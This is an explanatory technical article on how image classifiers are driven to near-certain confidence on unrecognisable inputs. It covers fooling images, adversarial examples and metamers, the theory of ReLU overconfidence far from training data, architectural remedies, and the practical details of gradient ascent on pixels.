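# Optimising a classifier's input for high confidence: how it is done and what the results show about learned invariances

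## What it means to optimise an input for confidence

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. To optimise an input for confidence, someone picks a category and uses a search procedure to alter a picture, without changing the trained classifier, until the classifier assigns the picture to that category with near-certainty. The resulting picture often looks like television static or patterned wallpaper, and people cannot tell what it is supposed to be. A picture made this way to learn something about a fixed classifier is called a probe.

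### From pixels to confidence

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels and so 784 numbers. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a usual size for networks trained on ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories), has 150,528. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the values coming in and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The values that come out of a layer are its activations. The last layer yields one number per class, the logit, which may be large or small, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂, …, zₙ of n classes into probabilities:

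pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Each pₖ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. Confidence in class k is pₖ. Calling a network "certain" means only that its confidence is close to 1.

Suppose a toy classifier with the classes cat, dog and bus gives a picture logits of 5, 2 and 1. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Adding 100 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. Raising the cat logit by 5 increases the confidence in "cat" to 0.9995, but so does lowering the dog and bus logits by 5. A search for confidence can therefore succeed without raising the cat logit. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximised the logit instead of the probability in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Even in a 1,000-class network whose other 999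 logits are all equal, a lead of a little over 16 is enough for 99.99% confidence.

The formula also has no output for "none of these". Even when a picture belongs to no class, the probabilities of the listed classes still sum to one. The closest the network can come to indicating that no class fits is to give every class the same probability. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) would prefer this output for inputs that a person would put in no category.

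A confidence of 0.9 does not guarantee a 90% chance of being right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the average confidence of LeNet, an early digit-reading network, was close to its accuracy, while that of the much deeper ResNet was well above its accuracy. More recent vision models are often underconfident, according to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025). Both papers' comparisons average over images that have a correct label. An image of nothing in particular, such as static, has no correct label, so a network's good calibration on test photographs is no reason to trust its confidence on such an image.

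### What training fixes and what the search moves

Training sets the weights in those weighted sums, starting from a set of labelled examples. People photographed things and put the photographs online, and other people labelled them. The training distribution describes how often this process produces each combination of picture and label, and the training set is a finite sample from it. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights step by step so that confidence in the correct label rises on average across the sample.

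Optimising an input keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the pixels, whereas training does the opposite. Simonyan and colleagues point out that the procedure is nearly the same in both cases. Backpropagation, which computes how a network's output would respond to a small change in any quantity feeding into it, works for pixels as well as for weights. But the two problems are constrained very differently. During training, a million photographs influence the same weights, and a change that helps with one may hurt with another. An input search on ImageNet adjusts 150,528 pixel values to meet a single target, and unless someone adds a further rule, nothing in that target favours images that look like photographs.

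### Unfamiliar inputs, invariance and spatial frequency

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike anything the process that produced the training data would plausibly yield. For a classifier trained on handwritten digits, a photograph of a zebra is OOD, but a new handwritten 7 is not, even though its exact pixels never occurred in training. The formal definitions apply to whole datasets rather than single pictures. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as OOD when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from the one in training. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when sketches of animals replace photographs of the same animals. Under semantic shift, the categories change, as when a new animal appears. An earlier survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021),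 classifies slightly altered real pictures as covariate shift, which makes sense because they still have a correct label. Optimised static fits neither category well. For single pictures we have to use the looser definition, which makes being OOD a matter of degree.

An invariance is a change of input that leaves the network's output, or its activations at some chosen layer, the same. Recognition depends on invariances, because a useful classifier has to give the same answer when a cup moves to the left of the frame or the light dims. But a network may also have invariances nobody wanted. Which ones it has depends on the layer. If two different pictures produce identical activations at one layer of a feedforward network (one in which values only travel onward), they also produce identical activations at every later layer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent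 invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, conclude that invariance can only stay the same or grow from one layer to the next.

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness or colour varies across a picture, measured here in cycles (light to dark and back again) per picture width. A clear evening sky that fades from pale at the horizon to dark overhead is a low-frequency pattern. A fine chessboard in which every pixel differs from its neighbours is a high-frequency pattern, and on a picture 224 pixels wide it reaches the limit of 112 cycles. Real pictures contain both low and high frequencies, which can be separated with a low-pass filter, a kind of blur. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines the low-frequency part of an image as what the filter lets through and the high-frequency part as the original minus that.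 *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes how natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, whereas an input search that can set every pixel freely tends to fill the picture with high-frequency noise. A low-frequency constraint is a rule that prevents this.

### Adversarial examples, fooling images and metamers

Three kinds of search produce images that networks and people classify differently, and writers often fail to distinguish the three. All of them keep the network's weights fixed, but they differ in what else they keep fixed and in their objective.

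An adversarial example begins with a real picture that the network classifies correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They fix the picture x and a wrong label l, then look for the smallest change r that makes the network assign l to x + r while keeping all pixel values in the permitted range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss on the wrong label. In their best-known illustration, the network labels every altered photograph "ostrich", although a person still sees the original subject in each. The search aims for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, rather than for high confidence.

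The search for a fooling image has no original to stay close to. It fixes only the target class, starts from random noise or a blank canvas, and looks for whatever picture gives that class the highest confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) coined the name in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* for cases where people cannot recognise the result. People judge this afterwards; it is not part of the objective, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures. When the aim is to interpret a unit, the same search with extra rules that favour natural-looking pictures is called feature visualisation. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) found in *SPOOF* that current architectures can still be fooled. They consider this in some respects a worse failure than the adversarial kind, because the picture rarely has anything to do with the class at any stage. That seems right about the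 shape of the learned function, but the practical danger is less clear, because a camera will seldom record such a picture unless somebody puts one in view.

A metamer search starts from noise and adjusts it until its activations at a chosen layer match those of a reference picture. It minimises ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖², where x is the picture being adjusted, x₀ is the reference, and Φ gives a picture's activations at that layer. The result can differ from x₀ in any way that Φ ignores. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used this objective, with an added penalty for unnatural pictures, to sample the images that a network treats as equivalent. Feather and colleagues took the word "metamer" from colour vision, where it refers to physically different lights that look the same. They found that metamers from late layers are often unrecognisable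 to people.

A metamer and a fooling image may both look like noise and receive a confident label, but they are evidence of different things. A metamer is matched to a reference, so if the network gave the reference 60% confidence, a well-matched metamer gets about 60% too. Together they show an invariance, because two different inputs produce the same response. A fooling image on its own shows only that one input gets a high score. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of pictures that maximally excite a unit, which are only a few instances from a vast set and give poor insight into how a picture can change without altering the unit's response. Their method treats the search for invariances and the search for adversarial examples as one problem with the signs reversed. It finds invariances by moving the picture as far as possible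 from a reference while holding the unit's response steady. To find adversarial examples, it pushes the response away from its original value while keeping the picture close to the reference.

Some searches fall between these kinds. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, starts with a correctly classified photograph, as an adversarial search does, but requires the change to exceed some bound and the label to stay correct. If the search runs far enough, it turns the photograph into coloured noise that keeps its old label. The result can be described both as a fooling image reached from a real picture and as an unwelcome invariance, since the classifier gives the photograph and the noise the same label.

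### Origins up to 2014

Researchers worked backwards from a network's output before deep learning. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, computed inputs that would yield a given output and noted that the answer is not unique and depends on where the search begins. Modern work starts with *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the name activation maximisation and studied what units in the upper layers respond to. Erhan and colleagues fixed the trained parameters, filled a small image with random pixel values, and repeatedly changed it in the direction that most increased one unit's activation. After each step they rescaled the image so that its overall magnitude matched that of the training examples. To their surprise, nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern, which they took as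 a fair representation of what the unit responds to. Their networks had learned without labels and so had no class confidence to maximise. Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the class scores of an ImageNet classifier. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) still states the problem in essentially the same form as the 2009 paper.

Until then, researchers had used optimised images as illustrations. Szegedy and colleagues gave a reason to distrust them. They remarked that looking at the real images that most activate a unit explains nothing about how the network behaves on the rest of its possible inputs, and they found adversarial examples close to every image they tried. Two papers from December 2014 were about inputs that are not close to real images. Nguyen and colleagues reported that networks classified images that no one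 could recognise with near certainty. Goodfellow and colleagues, in an appendix on what they called "rubbish class" examples, argued that elaborate searches were hardly necessary to find such inputs, because the networks they tested behaved sensibly only in a thin region around the training data.

These papers left open two readings of a fooling image, an input that the network classifies with high confidence but no person would recognise. The optimised pattern may contain, in exaggerated form, something that also drives the network's answers on ordinary photographs, in which case it is a clue to what the network has learned. Or it may come from a part of the input space that the training data did not cover, and reflect little more than how the network's function happens to extend there. The two readings need different tests, and a confidence of 99.99% is compatible with either.

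## Why networks are confident far from their training data

A search for high confidence rarely fails, and a two-class classifier with no hidden layers shows why. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values x. If w is the first class's weights minus the second's, the difference between the two logits, called the margin, is w·x, and the confidence in the first class is 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x)). A picture with a margin of 2 gets a confidence of 0.88. Multiplying all its pixel values by five raises the margin to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995. The brighter picture contains no new evidence for the class, but it lies further from the boundary between the classes, and a linear classifier's confidence depends only on that distance.

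### Many small changes add up

Multiplication soon pushes pixel values past the maximum an image file can hold. A search can also raise the margin by changing each pixel slightly, and this works better the more pixels there are. Suppose a picture has 150,528 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Starting from mid-grey, the search raises each pixel by 0.1 where its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.1 where the weight is negative. Each change adds only 0.001 to the margin, but together they add about 150. Raising the margin from −2 to 10 takes a change of 0.008 per pixel, or about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

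The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. Raising or lowering each pixel value at random typically moves the margin by only about 0.39, because most of the contributions cancel. Changing each value by the same amount in the favourable direction moves the margin 388 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixel values.

Goodfellow and colleagues generalised this. If no pixel changes by more than ε and the n weights have average size m, the weighted sum can grow by as much as εmn when every change has the favourable sign. They argued that deep networks behave similarly because their designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. When they changed an image of a handwritten 4 by increasing amounts along one such direction, the ten logits changed piecewise linearly, and the network kept misclassifying the image over a wide range.

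This account has met serious objections as an explanation of adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the exact points along a line where a network switches from one linear piece to the next. A normal input and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the adversarial direction crossed more pieces than a random one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) adds that less linear classifiers are no more robust. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that not every linear classifier is vulnerable. The distance from a picture to the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖, so a small change is enough to cross it only if |w·x| is small compared with ‖w‖. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states this condition in full. In the example above, the distance is about 0.5, while the mid-grey picture has a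 length of 194.

A search for a high-confidence input can recompute, after every step, the direction that raises confidence. The network therefore doesn't have to be strictly linear, as long as many small contributions keep adding up.

For their "rubbish class" tests, Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 samples of random noise to several MNIST classifiers and counted any confidence above 0.5 as an error. A maxout network (whose units output the largest of several weighted sums) erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. A linear softmax classifier erred on 59.8%, so the effect does not require depth. However, the noise followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of the values fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Part of the result therefore comes from the size of the input values, as in the multiplication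 example.

The errors were also spread unevenly across classes. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false positives "5" and none "8". Getting a chosen class takes a little optimisation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, taking one gradient step from random noise towards the desired class succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, and 24.7% for "airplane", the hardest class.

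### The theorem for ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the multiplication example also applies to a large family of deep networks. A ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in such networks, passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. Each hidden unit is therefore either on or off for a given input. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), f(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row of weights per class.

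All inputs with the same pattern lie in a region bounded by flat sides. The region is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A finite number of units produces a finite number of regions. Together these cover an infinite space, so some must extend to infinity. Training does not break up these outer regions. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that no data points lie there to prompt further boundaries, so the network's last affine piece continues.

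The theorem applies to networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with average or max pooling, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations and a linear output layer. If V has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every input x and any ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a class k such that the network's confidence in k at αx is at least 1 − ε. As α grows without limit, the confidence tends to 1.

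The proof follows the ray that starts at the origin and passes through x:

1. The ray cannot leave a region and come back, because the region is convex. With finitely many regions, it must at some point enter one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, class k leads class j by α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ), where vₖ and vⱼ are the rows of V for the two classes.
3. Let k be the class with the largest vₖ·x. The first term then grows in proportion to α while the second stays fixed, so k's lead over every other class grows without limit and the softmax output for k tends to 1.

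"Almost every" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the largest vₖ·x. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate the assumption about identical rows. Dividing all the logits by a fixed temperature, a common way to correct overconfidence, does not help, because a large enough α cancels the division. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the result to cases where only some of the inputs grow. Its example is a network that receives a brain scan and a time, and only the time becomes large.

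### Images cannot go to infinity

Pixel values have an upper limit, though. A picture with even one fully bright value cannot be scaled up, and a uniform mid-grey picture can at most be doubled. The theorem applies only as α goes to infinity and guarantees nothing within this range, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues are ordinary image files with every pixel in range, so the theorem cannot explain them.

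Hein and colleagues also measured confidence with pixel values limited to the permitted range. They multiplied uniform random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence, then reduced every value above 1 to 1. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After clipping, 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence from the MNIST network, and 99.9% did from the CIFAR-10 network. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values are clipped to full brightness, so a typical image is nearly white with darker specks. High confidence on meaningless images therefore also occurs within the permitted range, but this is an experimental finding about these particular networks and does not follow from the theorem.

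### Telling classes apart without modelling the data

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis, which does not rely on infinite rays, is that networks are confident on these inputs because they are discriminative models. Such a model learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the picture, but not p(x), which describes how likely the picture is to occur. To separate the classes, it divides up the entire input space, and the region it assigns to a class may be far larger than the part that the class's examples fill. A synthetic picture can therefore lie deep inside the "starfish" region and still be nowhere near a photograph of a starfish.

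A black-and-white image of only 9 × 9 pixels has 2⁸¹ possible patterns, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, while MNIST has 60,000 training images. A digit classifier for images of this size has to distribute its confidence over the ten digits for every possible pattern.

A classifier that computes p(y|x) exactly can still be highly confident far from its training data. Suppose that two equally common classes differ in a single measurement, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 around −1 in class A and around +1 in class B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B given a measurement x is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). At x = 10 this is 0.999999998, even though 10 is nine standard deviations above class B's average and class B almost never produces it. The probability is so high because class A is about 485 million times less likely to produce that value. It measures how likely B is relative to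 A, not whether the measurement belongs to either class. With images, the learned p(y|x) may also be wrong in regions without training data, because training never checks the network's output there.

A generative model, which learns the joint probability p(x, y), could in principle be used to detect a fooling image by its low p(x) and discount the label. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this on ImageNet because the generative models of the time did not scale to it. But when Goodfellow and colleagues tried a generative model of MNIST digits that could also classify them, small adversarial changes produced an error rate of 97.5%. The estimate of p(x) is also learned, and it can be wrong in regions without training data. Hein and colleagues cite later findings that generative models can assign high density to images unlike anything they were trained on.

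### Confidence on natural images from elsewhere

Networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones, so their confidence works fairly well for telling the two apart. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) trained each network on one of five small image datasets and tested it on images from the other four. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 50%. The networks averaged 87.7%, ranging from 78.6% for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) to 96.3% for MNIST. Networks trained first on ImageNet and then on a more specialised task, such as recognising flowers or breeds of pet, averaged 99.0%.

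Their explanation starts from the final layer. Let h be the activations entering it and wₖ the weights of class k. Without its constant term, the logit for class k is ‖wₖ‖ ‖h‖ cos θₖ, where θₖ is the angle between wₖ and h. High confidence therefore normally requires activations that are large and point roughly along one class's weight vector. Training spreads these vectors out fairly evenly, which leaves wide low-confidence zones between them. The earlier layers respond strongly to features that distinguish the training classes, and most unfamiliar images lack those features or combine them in odd ways. In an example with three classes of digits, images of digits produced activations of length 8 to 10 and a confidence of 1.0. Four pictures of clothing produced lengths of 1.3 to 3.9 and confidences between 0.56 and 0.99.

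When Pearce and colleagues froze the final-layer weights in poorly spread arrangements, accuracy on digits hardly changed, but the AUROC for distinguishing digits from clothing fell from about 99% to between 70% and 74%.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found the same tendency across eight image and text datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, activations in the later layers shrank, and the constants in the network came to dominate its output. A classifier's probabilities then moved towards the overall class frequencies, which are the best prediction possible without using the input.

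These results are averages over images that nobody selected for their effect on the network, whereas a search is designed to find exceptions. In the linear example, random changes of 0.1 per pixel shift the margin by about 0.39, so a shift of 10 would be about 26 standard deviations from the mean, too rare to find by any feasible amount of random sampling. A search that can compute the favourable direction can produce that shift in one step.

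Hein and colleagues measured how large the difference is in real networks. They blurred random noise to give it more low-frequency structure, recorded each network's highest class confidence on it, and then searched for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel that would raise that confidence. SVHN in the table is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Training set | Mean confidence on real test images | On random noise | On optimised noise |
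|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

On MNIST, using confidence to tell real digits from noise gave an AUROC of 0.998 for the random noise and 0.031 for the optimised noise. The second score is so far below 0.5 because the network was more confident about the optimised noise than about nearly all real digits.

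Kang and colleagues found the reverse effect with adversarial versions of MNIST digits, which produced larger activations than the originals and moved the network's predictions away from the cautious average. They suggest that the optimisation aligns the activations with the network's weights. Activations can also grow even when the input has not been optimised. In a network that estimated age from faces, blurring the pictures shrank the activations, but speckled noise enlarged them and raised the predicted age, perhaps because the network responded to uneven texture as it does to wrinkles.

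Pearce and colleagues do not claim that their findings extend to adversarial inputs, but they did test synthetic inputs. They gave a digit classifier about 100 million random 9 × 9 patterns and kept those with the highest confidence. These patterns were noisy but contained features resembling those of digits, which lends some support to the idea that fooling images exaggerate learned features. However, the sample covered only one in 2⁵⁴ of the possible patterns, and an optimiser could find patterns that random sampling misses.

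They also found that failures on natural images were due more to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have similar activations before the final layer, than to the softmax layer. They attributed an average loss of 7.4 percentage points of AUROC to overlap and 4.2 points to the softmax layer. This overlap is an unwanted invariance, and no method that uses only these activations can detect it.

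### Changing the architecture

Some classifiers do become uncertain far from their data. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each training example adds a term to the logits that shrinks with distance from that example. Hein and colleagues proved that all the logits therefore approach zero far from the data, making all classes equally likely. Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF network made no errors on their random noise. But RBF units respond only near particular points and generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deep versions well.

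Training methods such as the one in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs without changing the architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) changes the output layer by adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The logit for this class is a positively weighted sum of the squared final activations, so it eventually exceeds the ordinary logits, which grow only in proportion to the activations. For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues proved that the extra class eventually has the largest logit along almost every ray.

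They tested this on random pictures multiplied by 10,000. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a standard CIFAR-10 network accepted all of these inputs as familiar, and theirs accepted none. On more realistic unfamiliar images, the acceptance rate fell from 51.1% to 6.0%. The squared logit probably contributed little to that second improvement. Both the extra class and a simpler "none" class without squaring learned from 300,000 additional images, and the simpler version reached 5.7%.

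*NeuralFoil* (2025), a tool that predicts the airflow around wing sections, corrects this more directly by subtracting a penalty from its confidence logit. The penalty is the squared distance between the input and the average training example, measured relative to the spread of the training data. Confidence therefore tends to zero as the input moves away from that average in any direction.

Guarantees of this kind hold only in the limit, which a search for fooling images does not reach. Suppose one final activation g gives a class a logit of 5g, another class a logit of 0, and the extra class a logit of 0.1g². The extra class has the largest logit once g exceeds 50. At g = 10, however, the logits are 50, 0 and 10, and the network gives the first class a probability of almost 1. An optimiser only has to find an image that produces g = 10. Rashid and colleagues left training on adversarial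 examples to future work.

Many current networks use layer normalisation, which prevents logits from growing without limit. It rescales the activations within a layer to a standard size, whatever the size of the input, so the values computed from them stay bounded. Batch normalisation, which rescales with statistics from the training data, gives no such guarantee, as Rashid and colleagues point out. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps its expected output bounded after training to convergence on a squared-error loss. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The proof depends on how training proceeds, since they also showed that no single bound covers all the networks with layer normalisation that fit the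 training data equally well. Even with bounded logits, a network can be highly confident, because near-certainty only requires one class's logit to be modestly larger than the others.

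## Optimising the input by gradient ascent

Anyone who has a trained classifier's weights can compute, for every pixel at once, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the score of a chosen class. Gradient ascent repeats this computation and moves the pixels a little each time:

1. Put the classifier in evaluation mode, keep its weights fixed and choose a target class k.
2. Choose a starting image x₀ with pixel values between 0 and 1.
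3. Choose an objective J(x), such as the confidence in class k or its logit, with or without a penalty that favours some images over others.
4. Compute the gradient ∇J(xₜ) by backpropagation and take a step of size η: x′ = xₜ + η∇J(xₜ).
5. Project x′ back to valid pixel values by setting everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1. The result is xₜ₊₁.
6. Go back to step 4 until the confidence in class k reaches a threshold or the steps run out.

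Evaluation mode matters because two common components work differently in training mode. Dropout switches off random units, so the same image would get a different score each time. Batch normalisation rescales activations using statistics from the current batch, so images in the same batch would affect one another's scores.

### Start, step size, pixel limits and stopping

Starting from a featureless image makes the result easier to interpret, because any pattern in the result must have come from the optimisation. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros. Their network took images with the average training image subtracted, so an image of zeros represented that average, which they added back at the end. Random noise is the usual alternative, and has the advantage that each run starts from a different image.

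If the steps are too large, the image jumps past the places where the score is high, and the confidence swings up and down. Steps that are too small only slow the process down. Many people use Adam, an optimiser that scales each pixel's step by the recent size of its gradient. In *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026) ran Adam for 200 steps with a step size of 0.01, starting from Gaussian noise. At roughly 0.01 per step, a pixel value can move by about 2 over the run, twice the valid range.

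Clipping after every step is the simplest way to keep pixel values valid. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that this can disrupt optimisers that use momentum, because it changes the image after the optimiser has updated it. Clipping only inside the objective avoids this problem, but a pixel that drifts past a limit then has zero gradient and may stay there. Optimising over w after a change of variables such as x = (1 + tanh w)/2 keeps every pixel in range. The gradient weakens near the limits, though, and a pixel at 0.99 responds about 1/25 as much to a change in w as one at 0.5.

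Some searches limit pixel values only through a penalty. Ukaye and colleagues subtract 0.001 times the sum of squared pixel values to stop the values from growing without bound. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers*, penalise the sum of how far each value lies outside the range from 0 to 1. Penalties discourage invalid values but don't rule them out, and an input with large enough values can get high confidence from their magnitude alone, so the range is worth checking at the end of the search.

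The stopping rule depends on the purpose. Stopping at a confidence threshold works for finding out whether a high-confidence input exists. A fixed number of steps is better for comparing networks, because each network gets the same amount of optimisation. Ukaye and colleagues compare networks this way in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. For each organisation's network, their server uses the highest logit it reaches for a class as an indication of how much that network has learned about the class.

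The final confidence should be measured on the saved image file, because saving rounds each pixel value to one of 256 levels, which erases any change smaller than half a level.

### Probability, log-probability or logit

Let gⱼ be the gradient of logit zⱼ with respect to the pixels. Let ḡ be the average of this gradient over the other classes, weighted by their current probabilities. The gradients of the three usual objectives are then:

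- logit: ∇zₖ = gₖ
- log-probability: ∇log pₖ = (1 − pₖ)(gₖ − ḡ)
- probability: ∇pₖ = pₖ(1 − pₖ)(gₖ − ḡ)

*ECSEL* (2026) derives the formula for the probability in an equivalent form, and *S⁴ST* (2024) does so for the log-probability. The factors in front determine how far a step of fixed η moves the image:

| Confidence pₖ | Factor for probability | Factor for log-probability | Factor for logit |
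|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

A 1,000-class network that rates all classes equally likely gives each a confidence of 0.001. The gradient of the raw probability contains a factor that is about 250 times smaller at this confidence than at 0.5. A step size suited to the middle of the range therefore hardly changes the image. The confidence stays flat for a long time and then rises sharply, or the steps run out before it rises. If the class starts at a confidence of one in a million, the factor is a thousand times smaller again.

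Taking the logarithm solves this problem by removing the factor pₖ. Since the two gradients point in the same direction, rescaling every step to a fixed length would also work, and Adam roughly does this. But rescaling doesn't help if the objective includes a penalty. The penalty's gradient keeps its full size while the probability's gradient is tiny, so the penalty can pull the image back towards blankness before the confidence has begun to rise.

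Gradient ascent on the probability or log-probability stalls once the classifier is nearly certain of the target class. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shows that the log-probability gives practically no gradient at high confidence, while losses based on logits still provide one. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes the target logit's lead over the others rising quickly and then levelling off. Both papers study adversarial examples, where a larger lead can help an image fool other networks, but the stall is harmless if the goal is only 99.99% confidence.

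A search can also stop because it has reached a local optimum, an image that no small change improves. The gradient is close to zero in both cases, but dividing it by pₖ(1 − pₖ), or by 1 − pₖ for the log-probability, tells them apart. If what remains is still large, the softmax has saturated. If it is near zero too, the image is at a stationary point. (Pixels at their limits complicate this, since their gradients may point outside the valid range.)

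The logit gradient also points in a different direction, because it leaves out ḡ. Suppose a three-class network gives the starting image logits of 2, 0 and 0, for a confidence of 0.787 in the first class, the target. One search raises the target logit and ends at (5, 0, 0). Another keeps the target logit at 2, lowers the other two and ends at (2, −3, −3). Both reach a confidence of 0.987, but the second image may show no more of the target class than the starting image did. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) finds the same ambiguity in heat maps of the image regions that support a class. These maps can mix up evidence for one class with evidence against the others.

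Maximising the logit prevents this shortcut but may not produce high confidence. For example, maximising the logit for one breed of spaniel can raise the logits of similar breeds just as much, leaving the confidence below 0.5. A sensible compromise is to maximise the logit and stop when the confidence reaches the threshold.

Even a higher target logit is ambiguous, because the usual training loss doesn't stop all the logits from rising together on some pictures. Recording all the logits before and after the search shows whether the target rose, the others fell or they all shifted together. Ukaye and colleagues need to compare logits across networks, so they subtract a baseline, the average optimised logit of the previous round's shared model.

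The evidence on which objective gives better pictures is mostly the visual judgement of the people who made them. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability and found the results "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation that suppressing the other classes is the problem. *Feature Visualization* (2017) also reports better-looking images from logits, but considers another explanation, that optimising through the softmax is harder. It reports that using the LogSumExp of the logits, a more tractable route to the same softmax objective, seemed no better than using the raw probability. If tiny gradients at low confidence were the whole problem, this should have helped, so the result favours the suppression account somewhat, but it doesn't settle the question because the log-probability still saturates near certainty.

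### Recognisability against confidence

Nguyen and colleagues ran the best-known version of this search in 2014 on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255, about one brightness step, and followed the gradient of the softmax probability until the probability reached 99.99%. This happened quickly, and most of the resulting images were unrecognisable.

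The experiment partly repeated one by Simonyan and colleagues, who had maximised Sₖ(I) − λ‖I‖², where Sₖ is the logit for class k and the second term, L2 regularisation, penalises large departures from the average image. Their images contained features people could recognise, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, and often showed several views of the object at once. But they had not reported any confidences, so it was unclear whether the network classified the images with high confidence.

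The two experiments differ in both the objective and the penalty, so comparing them directly does not isolate the penalty's effect. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also ran their own search with L2 regularisation, multiplying the mean-subtracted image by 1 − γ after each step, with γ set to 0.01. The pictures became more recognisable, and the average confidence fell to 98.591%.

The decay causes this small loss of confidence. A pixel stops moving away from the average when the decay cancels the gradient step, at a distance of about η/γ times the pixel's gradient. With γ = 0.01, that is about 100 times the size of the gradient step. As the confidence approaches 1, the gradient of the probability shrinks towards zero while the decay continues, so the two balance at a confidence below 1.

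In another variant, they reduced γ to 0.001, blurred the image slightly after each step to mildly limit high frequencies, and set its faintest pixels to zero. Then they lowered the step size and increased the blur. Decay and blurring do not depend on the step size, so smaller steps made the regularisation much stronger relative to the gradient. Many classes no longer reached 99% confidence, but some of the pictures were clearer.

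Making the images recognisable therefore lowered AlexNet's confidence somewhat, but the L2-regularised images still scored well above its median for real photographs. That median was 60.3% on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. AlexNet is long out of date, but Gupta and colleagues also fooled newer networks, including ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

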